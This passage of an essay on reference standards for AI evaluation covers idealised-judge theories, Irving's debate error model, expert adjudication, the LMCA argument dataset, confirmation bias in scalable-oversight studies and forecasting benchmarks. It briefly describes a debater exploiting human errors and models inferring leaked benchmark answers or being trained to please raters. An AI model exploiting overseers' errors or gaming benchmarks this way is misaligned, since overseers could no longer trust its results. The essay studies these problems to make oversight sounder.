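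Some philosophers would say that an attitude that survives all possible reflection isn't an error, much as L. Jonathan Cohen argued about the conjunction fallacy. An evaluator can accept this for taste, or perhaps for morality, but not for questions of fact, because someone with no access to payslips can't work out what an applicant earns, however long they reflect.

Christiano's proposals depend heavily on the person doing the reflecting. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the 2012 version specifies how to hand the problem to simulated people but not how to extrapolate values. A comment on *Formalizing value extrapolation* says that a "village fool" would fail at the task, and asks how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent person is capable enough to succeed. More time, even centuries, won't help someone who becomes attached to a bad argument early and keeps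 elaborating it.

### Different people may reach different verdicts

Two people might reach different conclusions on reflection even if neither makes a mistake. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that there is no single correct way to extend our moral practices to a case like the pigs, and that how we would want to extend them depends on contingent features of human psychology. Different people might then endorse different extensions. Ethics also lacks the empirical feedback that would show one of these extensions to be wrong. Observers can record how moral opinion changes and where it converges, but the opinion people converge on may be mistaken.

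Firth's theory requires every ideal observer to react the same way. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends an advantage of this requirement, which is that two people arguing about an act disagree about the same thing instead of each reporting a private standard. But if fully informed, impartial observers could differ, the definition gives no verdict on the cases that divide them. Letting each person have their own ideal observer would restore a verdict, but then the two people would no longer be disagreeing.

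Brophy reports that defenders of reflective equilibrium compare rival equilibria as scientists compare theories, by scope, simplicity, explanatory power and fit with evidence. This comparison should eliminate some equilibria, but two moral outlooks can be equally simple and comprehensive. Yudkowsky expects some divergence, so his proposal requires more agreement to make something specific happen than to prevent something. It also leaves options open where humanity's future wishes are unpredictable. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the attempt is supposed to fail visibly and safely.

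An evaluator can be cautious in the same way. If there is good reason to think that informed, careful people would still disagree about a case, the case is indeterminate, and the evaluator shouldn't score any single answer as correct. But whether people agree now doesn't show whether a case is determinate. When they disagree, for example, one side may simply lack information.

### Can one mind hold all the relevant experience?

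Full-information accounts ask what a person would prefer after learning what every option is like. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that one person could learn this about whole lives. Reading about a life isn't the same as living it, so the judge would need something like first-hand experience of each. But someone who has lived as a worldly city-dweller, for example, can't then discover what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community and know nothing else. If the judge forgets each life before starting the next, they must recover all the memories at the end, and Sobel sees little reason to trust the preferences of someone who has just been through that.

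Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), argues that what a life is like depends partly on the personality of whoever lives it. A judge who could appreciate every possible life would need capacities and traits very unlike those of the person being advised, so it is unclear why that person should accept the judge's preferences.

Railton's distinction answers part of this, because the improved judge advises the actual person, with that person's limits in mind, rather than choosing a life for themselves. It doesn't explain how the judge could acquire the experience. A chain or network of advisers could spread the experience over many people, each of whom knows one kind of life well, but someone would still have to compare their reports without having lived all the lives.

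How much this matters depends on the model's task. Advising people on whether to leave a religious community requires the comparison that Sobel considers doubtful. Deciding whether a reply to a customer is rude requires much less knowledge, and a judge who has both written and received such replies may know enough.

### Assuming that people are mostly right

In 2025, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked with the ordinary judge instead of describing a better one. He assumed a limit on how often that judge is wrong and asked which conclusions would survive the errors. He was studying *debate*, a proposed method of supervising AI systems on questions too large for a person to check. Two AI systems argue about the answer, breaking the question into smaller ones until they reach questions a person can answer directly. Systematic human error is a weak point of the method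 because a debater can build a false conclusion on it.

Let *H* be the human who answers these small questions, *μ* a probability distribution over questions, and *ε* a number between 0 and 1. Irving's assumption is that *H* gives a wrong answer to at most a fraction *ε* of the questions:

Pr(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ

It doesn't specify which questions those are or require the errors to be random or independent, so all the raters may share them. It assumes that each question has a correct answer, so for moral questions it still needs a criterion of correctness, perhaps the verdict of an idealised judge.

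Irving then changes the rules of debate to match. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may pick any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction *ε* of questions under *μ*, and replace the human's answers to them with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only when she has an argument that would survive every such set of errors.

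For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and *ε* is 1%, so Bob can change ten answers. If Alice's case rests on one human answer, Bob changes it and wins. If it rests on the majority of answers to 21 different questions, and all 21 answers support her, Bob would have to change 11, which is one more than he can. Asking 21 raters the same question would not help Alice, because Bob would need to change the answer to only one question, however many people gave it.

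Bob has far too many possible questions to write out his choice for each one. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Whenever the debate reaches a question for the human, Cliff decides whether Bob rejects the human's answer. Restoring Cliff to the same state each time keeps the choices consistent, and sampling questions from *μ* shows whether Cliff rejects too many answers. But Cliff would need to have thought through a great deal in advance, and Irving has no complete solution to that. The rules' guarantees are also less clear when the debaters have limited abilities, as real ones do.

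### Wrong on 1% of which questions?

The assumption means little without a specified *μ*. Irving distinguishes the *natural distribution*, the questions people normally face, from the *induced distribution*, the questions that trained debaters put to them. The two may be very different, because debaters trained to win may learn to seek out questions that people get wrong.

Suppose people would answer 10,000 of a million ordinary questions wrongly, an error rate of 1%. If 400 of the 500 questions in a debate come from those 10,000, they will get 80% of the debate's questions wrong. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore gives no assurance that the debate's result is correct.

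Developers can observe the induced distribution by recording the questions trained debaters ask, but they may not know the natural distribution. Whichever they use, they are still assuming that people are wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of it.

The same problem affects ordinary evaluations. An estimate that raters are 99% accurate on everyday requests doesn't carry over to a benchmark of difficult or deceptive ones. It may also stop holding for a model's answers once the developer trains the model to please the raters.

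### Measuring ε without correct answers

Wei Dai asked how anyone could decide what *ε* should be. Irving had said that assumptions about humans should be testable by experiment, but many important questions have no correct answers to compare with the human ones.

Irving gave two replies. The first is that more resources sometimes produce more accurate answers, for example when a team of experts works on a question for longer. If developers also know *μ*, which he concedes is hard, they can spend the extra effort on a sample of questions to get some idea of *ε*. The second is that they can raise *ε* until debate no longer makes progress on the task they need done, then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing", but expects to have to set a number of safety parameters this way.

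The extra-effort method finds errors that more effort would correct. If a quick rater and a team of experts differ on 3% of questions, at least one of them is wrong on each of those (assuming that each has a single correct answer), but the 3% excludes any mistakes they share. The figure could therefore be far below the true error rate, and Wei Dai's objection still applies to the shared errors, which are the ones that worry an evaluator of shared bias. The affordability method shows how much human error the debate can tolerate while remaining useful, but doesn't estimate how much there is. If developers set *ε* at 1% and people are wrong on 3% of questions, the guarantee doesn't apply.

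The discussion of Irving's post also includes an analogy suggesting that even a small *ε* may be too strict a requirement. The analogy replaces the human with a perfect device that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice wants to establish that one particular program stops, but can't prove it herself. The device's answers about that program and every related one are a tiny fraction of its answers about all programs, so Bob can change all of those answers. Alice then loses, even though the device never made a mistake.

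The analogy assumes that Bob chooses which answers to change after he hears the question, and in the version with Cliff he does. The analogy may overstate the problem for human questions, because many of them have evidence from several unrelated directions. Defining *μ* over only the questions relevant to the dispute would also stop Bob from changing every relevant answer, but developers would then have to assume that people are rarely wrong about that subject. That assumption is the one most in doubt when everyone may share a bias about the subject, as with the treatment of pigs.

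## Using experts, discussion and assistance to get better judgements

Evaluators can't consult an idealised judge, but they can get better judgements from real people by hiring experts, giving them more time, letting them discuss the cases, or providing them with tools. Each method removes some errors and leaves others. Experts, for example, make fewer mistakes from ignorance, but they may all have learned the same mistake from the same textbook. Even professional philosophers' moral verdicts can depend on the order in which they read the cases.

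### Professional translators instead of crowd workers

WMT, an annual machine translation competition, ranks systems by human ratings. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked professional translators to rate some of the 2020 entries again. The translators rated ten translations of the same news articles for each of two language pairs, English to German and Chinese to English, without being told which were by people and which were by machines.

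WMT's own raters for Chinese to English were crowd workers, who compared each translation with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original. The professionals saw the whole source document and marked the errors they found. A minor error usually carried a penalty of 1 point, a major error 5, and a passage too garbled to analyse 25. To separate the effects of the raters and the method, Freitag and colleagues also had new crowd workers and a different group of professionals score the translations on the same scale from 0 to 6.

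| Rank, Chinese to English | WMT's ratings | Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation A | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human translation B | 9 (last) | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP (machine) | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

WMT's ranking correlated negatively with the ranking from the marked errors. Some of the crowd workers' ranking is probably noise, since their average scores on the 0–6 scale ran only from 4.83 to 5.11. But the raters also seem to have been biased. In English to German, WMT's raters ranked a translation that linguists had paraphrased as freely as they could last, while the professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues say this supports the view that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. But the evidence doesn't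 fully fit that view, because WMT's raters for German were researchers and translators, and the new crowd workers ranked the paraphrase fifth.

The change of raters also affected the evaluation of automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations. Most metrics agreed with the professionals better than WMT's raters did. When Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the Chinese–English comparison, however, the metrics' average rank correlation with the professionals fell from 0.44 to 0.16, while their correlation with WMT's raters rose from 0.31 to 0.43. This pattern would appear if the metrics and WMT's raters both underrated human translations, in which case using those raters as the standard would give the metrics credit for a shared error. A plausible cause is that many metrics measure similarity to a reference translation, which the crowd workers were also shown.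 With so few systems, though, none of these four correlations was statistically significant.

Error marking by professionals has since become a common gold standard for testing translation metrics, according to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023). The paper reports agreement between pairs of raters of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English. Averaging several raters' scores reduces the effect of their disagreements, but not of any preference they share, such as one for prose that reads like a professional's work.

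### Settling disagreements between eye specialists

*Adjudication* settles disputed labels by further review. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) used it for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists separately graded about 1,800 usable photographs on a five-point scale, then reviewed every image they had disagreed on until they reached consensus.

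The individual specialists had found between 74% and 82% of the cases which that consensus judged to be moderate or worse disease. Their majority vote found 88.1% (185 of 210) and classed 22 of the 25 missed cases as completely healthy.

Adjudication also removed some systematic errors. Krause and colleagues compared the consensus with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists and found 193 differences. The largest group, 69, came from missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels). Another 39 were about whether a mark was a sign of disease or a camera artefact. Dust and lens defects leave similar marks on many images, so they can repeatedly mislead a grader in the same way.

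The new model's improvement over the researchers' earlier one was larger when measured against the specialists' consensus than against their majority vote. The researchers measured each model by the probability that it would score a random diseased image above a random healthy one. The earlier model achieved 0.952 against the majority vote and 0.942 against the consensus, while the new model achieved 0.986 against both, so the improvement was 0.034 by the first standard and 0.044 by the second. The earlier model may have shared some of the majority's errors, but the study did not test this. The researchers had also tuned the new model on other images that specialists had adjudicated in the same way, so it may have learned the conventions of such panels.

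The specialists did not discuss images on which all three had agreed, so any unanimous mistake stayed in the reference standard. They also worked from the same single photographs, which are not enough to diagnose some cases of retinal swelling.

### Conformity, and the errors nobody raises

In the invented case of the confident falsehoods, suppose five raters judge all 200 falsehoods and each rater has a 90% chance of accepting each one. All five will accept about 118 (200 × 0.9⁵), and a panel that discusses only disagreements will never discuss these. At least one rater will reject each of the other 82. The panel will correct all 82 if it always recognises the better argument, but only about 2 if its members go along with the majority.

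Both panels end in complete agreement, so the evaluator can't tell from the final labels which one they have. To find out, the evaluator can record each rater's verdict and reasons before the discussion and include some cases with known answers. If the panel usually ends up right on cases where only one member started out right, its members are probably responding to reasons. A random sample of the cases where all the raters agreed before the discussion should go to a fresh panel or a different kind of test, since the original raters have nothing to argue about.

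### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, combines expertise, time and discussion to judge arguments about questions that have no answer key. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question *conceptual* if nobody has access to the correct answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can make progress by debating arguments. Most philosophical questions are like this. The raters read a text called a *position* and judge a critique of it rather than decide whether, say, utilitarianism is true, because people who disagree about a conclusion may still agree about whether an objection to it succeeds.

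One argument is meant to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while the AI model Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone could accept it without accepting any moral claim. According to another critique, the "ought" is hidden in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. This critique received 0.95, 1 and 1 from the raters.

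The rubric has seven scores, each from 0 to 1:

- *Centrality*: how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false.
- *Strength*: how far the critique refutes those claims.
- *Correctness*: how much of what the critique says is true.
- *Clarity*: how precisely a careful reader can tell what it means.
- *Dead weight*: how much of it contributes nothing.
- *Single issue*: whether it keeps to one point.
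- *Overall*: how good it is, all things considered.

Raters often can't tell whether a critique is a weak attack on a central claim or a strong attack on a minor one, so Cooper and colleagues rely on the product of strength and centrality. Suppose a position says that X and Y are independent, that each has a 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. Disproving X would cut this to 50%, a third less, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the attack is half successful, the product is 1/6. Raters start with this product as the overall score, then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors.

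Several rules target particular biases. Raters should judge a critique equally strong whether it says that a claim "is wrong" or "may not hold", if the reasons are the same. An appeal to authority should not raise the strength rating, and raters must not mark an objection down because they had already thought of it. The rule about confidence addresses exactly the bias in the invented case, but only a perturbation test on the raters would show whether they follow it.

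The September 2025 paper reports a dataset of 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions and 2,140 ratings by August 2026. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the critiques in the earlier version and all but 16 in the later one. A model's LMCA score therefore largely measures agreement with one careful person, with colleagues' ratings as a check.

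### How far discussion moved the ratings

To test the ratings, four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated 43 and 23 of them. At first, none of them saw the others' scores. They then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours over two meetings, and also spent some time discussing them in writing. They were told to change a rating only because of a consideration about the critique itself, never merely because others disagreed. The dataset includes both the original and revised ratings.

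The table shows how far different ratings were from the group's final average, as a weighted average of the differences on the rubric's scales.

| Ratings | Average distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Individual raters before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual raters after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| Emery Cooper, first ratings | 0.123 |
| Emery Cooper, after double-checking but before discussion | 0.077 |
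| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The fall after discussion doesn't alone show that the ratings became more accurate, because people who move towards one another also move towards their own average. Cooper's figures are more informative, because checking her own work cut her distance from the final average by more than a third before she had seen anyone else's scores. She could also see ratings from LLM judges at that stage, but felt that they added little to the benefit. Part of the initial distance therefore seems to have come from slips and oversights.

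The paper reports that raters often estimated by eye how much of a critique was correct, and got it wrong. The most common causes of large disagreements were different interpretations of the text and different views on how much detail a refutation needs. Raters also had trouble with vague critiques that hinted at a good objection the raters already knew. LLMs sometimes seemed to make a correct point by accident and then showed in the next sentence that they had not understood it. Experts may be especially likely to give vague critiques too much credit, because only someone who knows the good objection can read it into them.

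Discussion reduced most of the large disagreements to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters came to agree closely on the strength of a critique although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. Three disagreements remained large, including one about a critique of a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Its overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about how far the proposal had already taken this into account. The disagreements that remained after eight hours of discussion are some evidence that the raters did not simply give in to each other. But the raters were a small group with similar interests, and Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results.

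### What a ceiling of 0.85 means

According to Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate from how much the raters agree that a model with the best possible judgement would score only about 85 because the human ratings contain noise. In August 2026 the best models scored well below that.

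The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two sets of ratings have in common, so a ceiling of 0.85 implies that about 72% of the variance in the experts' ratings is stable and 28% is noise. Some of the stable part may come from a bias that all the raters share, rather than from merit. Suppose this bias accounts for 10 of the 72 percentage points and is unrelated to merit. A perfect judge of merit would then correlate with the ratings at only √0.62, or about 0.79, while a model that had also learned the bias could reach 0.85. The ceiling is estimated from the raters' agreement with one another, so it accounts for their noise but not their shared errors.

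*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* trained an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to predict the experts' ratings and tested it on held-out critiques. In one such test, the untrained model gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29% of 58 model-written critiques that the experts had rated at 0.1 or below, but to only 10% of 42 human-written critiques that they had rated in the same range. After training, it gave none of these critiques a score that high.

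The untrained model may have mistaken fluent or confident writing for good reasoning. The selection of critiques could also explain part of the gap. The dataset's creators used LLM judges to find model-written critiques that were hard to judge or that the judges rated highly, so some weak critiques were included because a judge had overrated them.

The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had not just memorised phrases from its training data. It could still have learned a cue that survives rewording. The human raters didn't see who had written a critique, except in some early ratings, but they could often tell when an LLM had. If this made them rate those critiques more harshly, a model trained on their ratings would learn the same prejudice and its score would go up. The study showed the reworded critiques only to the model. Showing raters the same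 argument in a human style and a typical LLM style would test whether they have this prejudice.

### When raters see the model's answer first

People often judge an AI system's answer after reading it, and sometimes with the system's help. *Scalable oversight* is the search for ways people can supervise systems that know more than they do. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether advice from the model being judged would help people find its mistakes.

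In one study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants first estimated how likely each was to be correct. They then saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. Next they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of points to research, written by the same model.

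Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model was right on 75% of the questions, so participants would have done at least as well by always accepting its answer. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, although the increase was smaller than when it was right. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. For the questions the model answered wrongly, experts thought only 39% of the list's suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

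Everyone in the experiment saw the model's answer, so the results don't show how people would have done by researching the questions without it. Misleading websites could account for some of the misplaced confidence. The participants were not experts, and the model is old. Recchia and colleagues warn against applying the result to stronger methods of oversight.

They also re-examined an influential 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and those who exchanged none did best. This suggests that many participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

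That strategy can improve accuracy without detecting any errors, but it produces a very bad reference standard. Suppose raters know the answers to 30% of the questions and copy the model on the other 70%, and the model is right 70% of the time on both sets. The raters' labels will be 79% accurate (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70), better than the model. But the model will match those labels on 91% of the questions (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70), although its true accuracy is only 70%. Every error in the labels is copied from the model, so a developer who trained the model on them would reinforce its errors.

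The simplest protection is to collect the raters' answers before they see the model's. When raters have to judge a particular piece of the model's work, the evaluator can ask them what is wrong with it as well as whether it is wrong. A rater who rejects a flawed solution but blames a sound step has reached the right verdict by luck. Evaluators can use *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) to check for this, because it contains flawed solutions from medicine, mathematics, science and other fields, and experts have identified the specific error in each solution.

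### Improving raters by degrees

An evaluator who can't reach the ideal can still improve the raters in steps and see which way their verdicts move. Suppose the evaluator randomly assigns raters to three groups, which judge the same 200 answers with 2, 10 or 60 minutes per answer. Half of each group sees the answers in confident wording and half in plain wording.

| Time per answer | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
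|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wording accepted | 62% | 54% | 49% |
| Plain wording accepted | 41% | 40% | 40% |

Acceptance of the plain versions hardly changes, so extra time has not simply made the raters stricter. If time makes them more accurate, the 2-minute group accepts too many confident versions. By the reasoning used for perturbation tests, the error rates of the 2-minute and 60-minute groups on the confident versions must add up to at least 13 percentage points. If at most 49% of the confident versions are actually acceptable, the 2-minute group is wrong on at least 13% of them.

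The figures don't show where the decline would end. Acceptance fell 8 points at the first step and 5 at the next. If each further step shrank in the same proportion, acceptance would settle at about 41%, close to the figure for plain wording. If an hour is enough to find everything that can be found, it could stop at 49%. And if the raters lack access to the evidence that would expose the remaining falsehoods, the true share could be 30%, and more time would not get them to that figure.

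The retinopathy grades are a real example of this kind of series. Individual ophthalmologists found 75% to 76% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, their majority vote found 84%, and the specialists' majority vote found 88%. The specialists' consensus found 100%, but only because Krause and colleagues used it to define which cases were diseased. Another kind of scan might reveal cases that the consensus missed.

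The direction of movement is informative only if the extra effort helps, and it may not. Recchia's participants became more confident in wrong answers after 20 minutes of research. The evaluator should therefore include questions of similar difficulty whose answers have been independently established, and check that the slower groups do better on them.

The evaluator can then score the model against each group. If the model's errors are independent of the raters' and it is right more than half the time, its agreement score should rise as the raters make fewer mistakes. If the score instead falls, for example from 88% to 83% to 79%, the model and the quick raters probably shared errors that the slower raters corrected. In that case 79% is the most trustworthy figure, though it may still include errors that the raters did not find in an hour.

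## Choosing a standard for forecasts

Discussion and extra time may not correct an error that a whole panel of forecasters shares. But most forecasting questions eventually resolve, and the outcome usually doesn't depend on what anybody predicted.

A single surprise is weak evidence of a shared error, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The error becomes visible over many questions. If forecasters give a 70% chance to each of 100 unrelated events and only 50 happen, their forecasts were almost certainly too high, however closely the forecasters agreed.

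### The Brier score

Researchers usually score probabilities with the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − y)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Evaluators average it over all the questions, and lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *b* but reports *p*. The score they should expect is

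b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = b(1 − b) + (p − b)²

The term b(1 − b) does not depend on what the forecaster reports. The term (p − b)² is zero if the forecaster reports what they believe and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the best expected score. Statisticians call such a scoring rule *strictly proper*. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between *p* and *y*, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

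Suppose a crowd and a model both assign a 70% probability to each event in a long series, and half of the events happen. An independent forecaster assigns each event 50%.

| | Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average Brier score | Squared distance from the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.29 | – |
| Model | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Independent forecaster | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

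The independent forecaster scores better than the crowd by 0.04 when both are judged against the outcomes. An evaluator who used the crowd's forecasts as the reference standard would give the model a perfect score and count the independent forecaster's correction as an error, as happened to Model B. The independent forecaster isn't especially skilled, because anyone can score 0.25 by always saying 50%. A forecaster who could tell which events would happen would score much lower.

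Shared errors can still cancel out when different kinds of question are pooled. Suppose the crowd gives 70% to 100 mergers and 70% to 100 court appeals, and 50 of the mergers and 90 of the appeals succeed. Overall, the forecasts look perfectly *calibrated*, meaning events given 70% happen 70% of the time, but they are 20 points too high for mergers and 20 points too low for appeals. The evaluator should therefore check calibration separately for each kind of question.

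Calibration alone can also favour the less useful of two forecasters. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is worse calibrated but knows more, and gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

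The error correlation described earlier for labels doesn't work for forecasts. Two forecasters who both say 50% for every toss of a fair coin will have identical errors on every toss, although neither has made a mistake.

### Few questions, or many that depend on one event

In the worked example, the 70% forecasts beat the 50% forecasts whenever more than 60% of the events happen. If the events are independent, the 70% forecasts will win by luck about 13% of the time with 20 events and about 2% with 100. Differences between real forecasters can be harder to detect. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that a fairly noisy forecaster would beat a perfect one 24% of the time in a 50-question tournament.

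Adding questions helps much less if they all depend on the same event. Suppose a party has a 50% chance of winning an election, and 100 events will all happen if it wins and none will happen if it loses. The 70% forecasts will then beat the 50% forecasts half the time, and by a wide margin (0.09 against 0.25).

Paleka and colleagues explain that a benchmark rewards gambling when many of its questions depend on the same election. A developer who wants to top the leaderboard may do better by assuming one election result in every answer than by averaging over both possible results. When many systems compete, the winner may simply be one that guessed the result correctly. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several periods with different starting dates, so that a single election affects only one of them.

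### Leaked answers and copied forecasts

Outcomes can take months or years to arrive, so researchers often *backtest* a model. They ask it about events whose outcomes are already known and try to limit it to information from before a chosen date. If later information leaks in, the model may seem to have avoided an error that every human forecaster made.

The choice of questions can reveal their answers. Whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100 was a reasonable question in 2021. But a model that can tell it is being tested in 2025, on questions that have all resolved, can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed before 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early and needed no forecasting, and that at least 10% of those in another were trivial for a model that knew when they had resolved.

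Search engines are another source of leaks. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and excluded pages dated after December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

A model can also copy the crowd's forecasts. Many benchmark questions come from prediction sites that publish these forecasts, so a finding that a model matches human forecasters may be circular. The researchers suggest giving the model the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the model improves on that forecast. In the worked example, the model's improvement is zero and the independent forecaster's is 0.04.

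### Who chooses the questions and who decides the answers

If no forecasting question covers a subject, any error that raters and models share about it will stay hidden, just as a lender can't use repayment records to find its mistakes about applicants who never received a loan. Users of the prediction site Polymarket favour questions about cryptocurrency prices and sport. Questions written from news reports tend to be about events that happened, because journalists rarely report that an event didn't happen.

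The mix of questions also affects which forecaster scores best. Paleka and colleagues describe a set in which half the questions are about events with a 50% chance and half are about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no special knowledge of the other events averages 0.125. A forecaster who has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions averages about 0.10, a lower and therefore better score. If the rare events are disasters, the evaluator may well prefer the forecaster with the worse average.

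Resolving a question can also require judgement, such as deciding whether the fighting in a country amounts to a civil war. Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions wrongly or controversially, and automated checks that rely on web search make mistakes on roughly 1% to 5% of questions.

Random mistakes of this kind do limited harm, but the people who resolve the questions may share the forecasters' bias. Suppose 50 of 100 events happen, but the resolvers wrongly count another 20 as having happened. The crowd's 70% forecasts will then look perfectly calibrated and score 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 for the accurate 50% forecasts. To reduce this risk, the evaluator can fix the criteria and the source of evidence before anyone makes a forecast, and hide the forecasts from the resolvers.

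### ForecastBench

ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark that tests AI systems' predictions of future events on a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions. None of the questions has a known answer when forecasters submit their predictions, which prevents the leaks that affect backtests. *Market questions* come from prediction sites, while a program generates *dataset questions* by filling in templates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict.

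Different systems answer different questions, so the organisers adjust the Brier scores for difficulty. According to Epoch AI, they then convert the result to an index on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. A new system appears on the main leaderboard only after 50 days, so that enough questions have time to resolve.

The human benchmark on ForecastBench is the median forecast of a group of *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. They were still ahead of every model in October 2025, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench. By July 2026 they had probably lost that lead. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically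 indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi AI's system, the highest ranked, was also the first to place above the superforecasters on market questions alone.

The comparison relies on the difficulty adjustment because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from those the current systems answer. The Forecasting Research Institute says that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, adds in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) that the superforecasters had to answer many questions under severe time pressure, and that developers now know where the dataset questions come from. In another post, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it quotes a superforecaster's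 warning that if enough systems are tested, one will beat the human score by chance.

A high rank also doesn't show that a system has avoided the crowd's errors. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* compared leading methods on 400 ForecastBench questions. Only its own method did significantly better overall than a simple baseline that copied the crowd's estimate on market questions and used past frequencies on dataset questions. ForecastBench also covers subjects unevenly. In an early breakdown that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts.

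### Reciprocal scoring

Some questions resolve too late to be useful, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Others never resolve, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented if a government had adopted it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a substitute for the outcome:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate.
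2. Each forecaster submits a forecast.
3. The organiser compares it with the median forecast of the other team and pays more the closer it is.

If everyone expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, the best way to predict its median is to estimate the truth. This holds only if at least one forecaster is certain to make a serious effort and the others know it. Otherwise everyone could submit the same lazy guess and collect the prize. The forecasters must also expect serious effort to lead different people to the same answer. In the researchers' mathematical model, each forecaster receives a noisy signal whose average is the true value, so the model rules out a shared bias by assumption.

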